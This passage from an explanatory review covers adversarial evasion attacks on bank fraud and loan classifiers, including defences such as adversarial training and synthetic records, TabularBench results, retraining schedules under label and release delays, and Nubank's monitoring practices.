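In the test closest to the bank's situation, Simonetto used MOEVA to generate valid attacked records, retrained each random forest on them, and then attacked the new forest with MOEVA again. The attack's success rate fell from 42% to 4% on the loan data, but only from 39% to 38% on the malware data. He doesn't report the retrained forests' accuracy on clean records, so we don't know whether retraining reduced it.

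Simonetto also tried a defence that uses approximate Shapley values to choose which features to protect. It pairs important features that an attacker can change and, for each pair, adds a column recording whether exactly one of the two is at or above its average. The attacker then has to keep these columns consistent too. The defence alone halved MOEVA's success rate on the loan forest to 20%, and combining it with retraining lowered the rate to 0.8%. An attacker could partly get around the defence by recomputing the extra columns after every change, much as CAA's repair step recomputes the instalment. Simonetto acknowledges that an adaptive attack might break the defence.

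He trained five neural network designs on the bank's own data with ordinary PGD attacks, then tested them with CAA, whose realistic attacks were not used in training. He also trained some versions on synthetic records, which a separate program generates to resemble real ones. The table gives the share of transactions from the "rejected" class that each network recognised before and after the attack.

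| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 74.3% → 43.3% | 75.8% → 75.5% | 77.4% → 74.8% |
| STG | 73.4% → 73.0% | 77.5% → 77.4% | 39.2% → 39.2% |
| TabNet | 78.3% → 26.2% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| TabTransformer | 23.6% → 19.2% | 13.6% → 10.5% | 72.5% → 70.2% |
| VIME | 73.9% → 8.1% | 72.7% → 1.2% | 74.3% → 31.9% |

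The thesis's main result is the rise from 43.3% to 75.5%. Its summary attributes the rise to combining adversarial training with synthetic records, but the table shows that adversarial training alone produced it, on one network. That network's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on clean data fell only slightly, from 0.418 to 0.415. MCC takes account of errors in both classes and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The network still misses about a quarter of the transactions it should reject, but it would miss almost as many without the attack.

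Results from the other networks show that the method is unreliable. STG resisted the attack without any special training, VIME became more vulnerable after adversarial training, and TabNet almost entirely stopped recognising transactions it should reject. A bank couldn't have chosen between such models on accuracy alone. Two versions of STG had clean accuracies of 66.2% and 66.3%, but the first caught 74.6% of the transactions it should reject and the second caught only 11.5%.

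None of these experiments tests whether explanation scores would reveal the attacks. Itzhakev and colleagues found that SHAP ranges missed most of the repaired attacks on intensive care records, which gives little reason to expect that explanation scores would work here.

### TabularBench

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) made the comparison public and much larger. It tests more than 200 models against CAA on five data sets, which cover botnet traffic, loans, malware, phishing addresses and the survival of intensive care patients. The models use the same five network designs and 14 training methods. Each method is either ordinary or adversarial training, with no synthetic records or with records generated in one of six ways.

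The loan data show most of the pattern. The first two columns of results give the share of bad loans recognised before and after the attack. The last column, from the thesis, gives the best result after the attack for any type of synthetic record.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with best synthetic records, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 7.9% | 73.9% → 70.3% | 78.5% |
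| RLN | 68.3% → 0.0% | 69.5% → 63.0% | 64.3% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 2.4% | 65.5% → 10.4% | 76.8% |
| STG | 66.4% → 53.6% | 15.6% → 12.1% | 81.2% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% |

After ordinary training, all five networks recognise about two thirds of the bad loans, but under attack that share ranges from zero to 54%. Robustness is therefore hard to predict from ordinary test results. After adversarial training with synthetic records, the correlation between the two on the loan data rises from 0.15 to 0.76.

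In 16 of the 20 combinations of network and data set, adding some type of synthetic record to adversarial training improved robustness. Simonetto and colleagues left malware out of this count because every malware model was already robust. CutMix, the simplest method, swaps half the columns between two real records of the same class. It came first in 7 of the 20 combinations, ahead of complex generative networks. No method was best everywhere, so a bank would have to try several on its own data.

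TabNet's 100% is probably not a success. These percentages cover only bad loans, so a network that refused every applicant would also score 100%. The benchmark excludes models whose performance collapsed, and it counts TabNet on loans among the four combinations where synthetic records did not help. Smaller gains in the table may also be misleading, since a network can recognise more bad loans just by refusing more people. The MCC values for the bank's data are better evidence because MCC also accounts for good loans that are refused.

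### Late labels and slow releases

A retrained model helps only once it is in service. At BGL BNP Paribas, the correct label for a transaction arrives about ten days after the transaction itself, and a new model spends four weeks in validation before release. The bank's security rules also forbid a model that updates itself continuously on live data. Simonetto studied how these delays change the choice of a retraining schedule. If $\delta_l$ is the label delay and $\delta_d$ the release delay, a model trained at time $t$ can learn only from transactions that arrived by $t-\delta_l$, and can judge only those that arrive from $t+\delta_d$ onwards. The gap between the newest training example and the first live decision is at least

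$$\delta_l + \delta_d = 10 + 28 = 38 \text{ days}.$$

The bank's data contain 1,093,587 transactions over 5.6 years, so the old model classifies about 20,000 transactions in that time. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), theoretical work on the cost of retraining typically leaves out this period. Some earlier work, such as *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020), had addressed late labels, but Simonetto's protocol adds the release delay.

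The protocol goes through the bank's transactions in chronological order. It trains a random forest on the first 400,000, uses it to classify the rest, and replaces it whenever a schedule calls for retraining and the delays have passed. Simonetto compared retraining at fixed intervals with 15 drift detectors, each of which triggers retraining when it detects a change in the inputs, the model's errors or its uncertainty. He scored each schedule by its MCC and by the number of retrainings, since releasing a model costs the bank far more than computing one.

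The table gives the MCC for fixed intervals, with each model trained on the latest 400,000 labelled transactions. (The thesis's own table seems to have its two delay labels swapped, so the columns here follow its text.)

| Retrain every | Roughly | MCC without delays | MCC with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 transactions | 10 days | 0.5908 | 0.5871 |
| 20,000 transactions | 5 weeks | 0.5887 | 0.5866 |
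| 100,000 transactions | 6 months | 0.5864 | 0.5851 |
| 400,000 transactions | 2 years | 0.5842 | 0.5836 |

Moving from a five-week to a ten-day schedule raises the MCC by 0.0021 without delays but by only 0.0005 with them, for four times as many releases. Simonetto estimates that 0.01 of MCC corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so delays reduce the gain from roughly 630 transactions to 150 over the whole test. A schedule that looks worthwhile in a test without delays may therefore not justify the extra releases in service.

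Delays also changed which detector was best. Page-Hinkley, which flags a drift when the model's accumulated errors exceed a limit, was the top method without delays, but HDDM-W, which also monitors errors, was the top method with them. HDDM-W did slightly better than the best fixed schedule, though the published MCC is 0.5871 for both. Its benefit is that it needed only 32 retrainings instead of 136, or about one every six weeks instead of one every ten days. Fixed intervals worked best for a bank willing to retrain no more than seven times in the whole period.

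These rankings are fragile. Simonetto picked the best settings using results from the full test, which a bank wouldn't have in advance. When he halved the release delay without retuning the detectors, only one of HDDM-W's 17 best settings stayed among the best overall. A bank that speeds up its validation should therefore choose its schedule again. On two public data sets, ignoring delays also made schedules look better than they were and changed their ranking. However, the advantage of fixed intervals for small budgets did not reappear.

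Careful tuning of the first model mattered about as much as retraining. At one low point, the untuned model had an MCC of 0.517. Retraining raised its MCC to 0.529, while a model tuned at the start and never retrained reached 0.543. But at the last point tested, the retrained model was slightly ahead, with 0.555 against 0.550.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), removing the label delay improved the overall result on one group of data streams but made it much worse on another group, INSECTS.

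### From natural drift to attacks

Simonetto's retraining study covers natural drift, such as changes in the economy or in clients' spending. It includes no evasion attacks, and he leaves the link between drift and attacks to future work.

The delay also applies to attacks. If a fraudster finds a working pattern today, the bank can't deploy a model retrained on labelled examples of it for at least 38 days. At five successful transactions a day, 190 would get through before then. Adversarial training in advance doesn't have to wait for labels of new fraud, but the hardened model still has to pass the four-week validation.

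The ranking of schedules probably doesn't carry over to fraud, because the economy doesn't react to a new model, whereas a fraudster can test each release and change method. Labels are also less certain. A fraud that nobody reports may stay in the data as a genuine payment, and a detector that monitors errors will then miss the mistake. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites evidence that detectors that monitor only the inputs miss a change in the correct answers if the inputs look the same as before, which is what a careful fraudster tries to achieve.

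The best training window may also differ. Natural drift affects many transactions, but 190 captured frauds make up less than 0.05% of a 400,000-transaction window, so they may barely change the classifier in ordinary retraining. The bank would need to give them more weight or generate variants of them, as in the retraining procedure for industrial plants.

### How Nubank describes its practice

Felipe Almeida, writing on the blog of the digital bank Nubank, describes how teams can protect models that make decisions in real time. He gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or losses avoided, so his account isn't evidence that the measures work.

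Almeida uses explanation scores differently from most of the detectors discussed so far. He recommends using SHAP charts before an attack to see which features matter and in which direction they push the classifier's score. The team then works out which of these features a user can manipulate, and monitors or removes them. He doesn't propose computing explanation scores for each incoming request to detect attacks.

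He recommends detecting attacks by monitoring business decisions as well as the model's inputs. Averages can hide an attack, so he also tracks extreme percentiles, such as the 1st and 99th, and looks at groups of customers separately. One sample alert fires if the share of card purchases refused over six hours is more than 20% below its level a week earlier. This alert suits large attacks but can miss small ones. Suppose a bank normally refuses 1,000 of 20,000 purchases, or 5%. If a fraudster gets 50 of those 1,000 accepted, the share falls to 4.75%, but the alert fires only below 4%.

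Almeida calls frequent retraining, with past exploits as training data, the only sustainable defence at scale. For a faster response, he describes switches that staff can flip without releasing new software. A switch can tighten the threshold for approving a loan, replace a manipulated feature with a neutral value, or activate a simpler model that doesn't use the feature. At a bank with a 38-day delay, these switches could limit losses while the new model goes through validation, if the bank has already validated the simpler model. However, a stricter threshold or a weaker model also refuses more honest customers.
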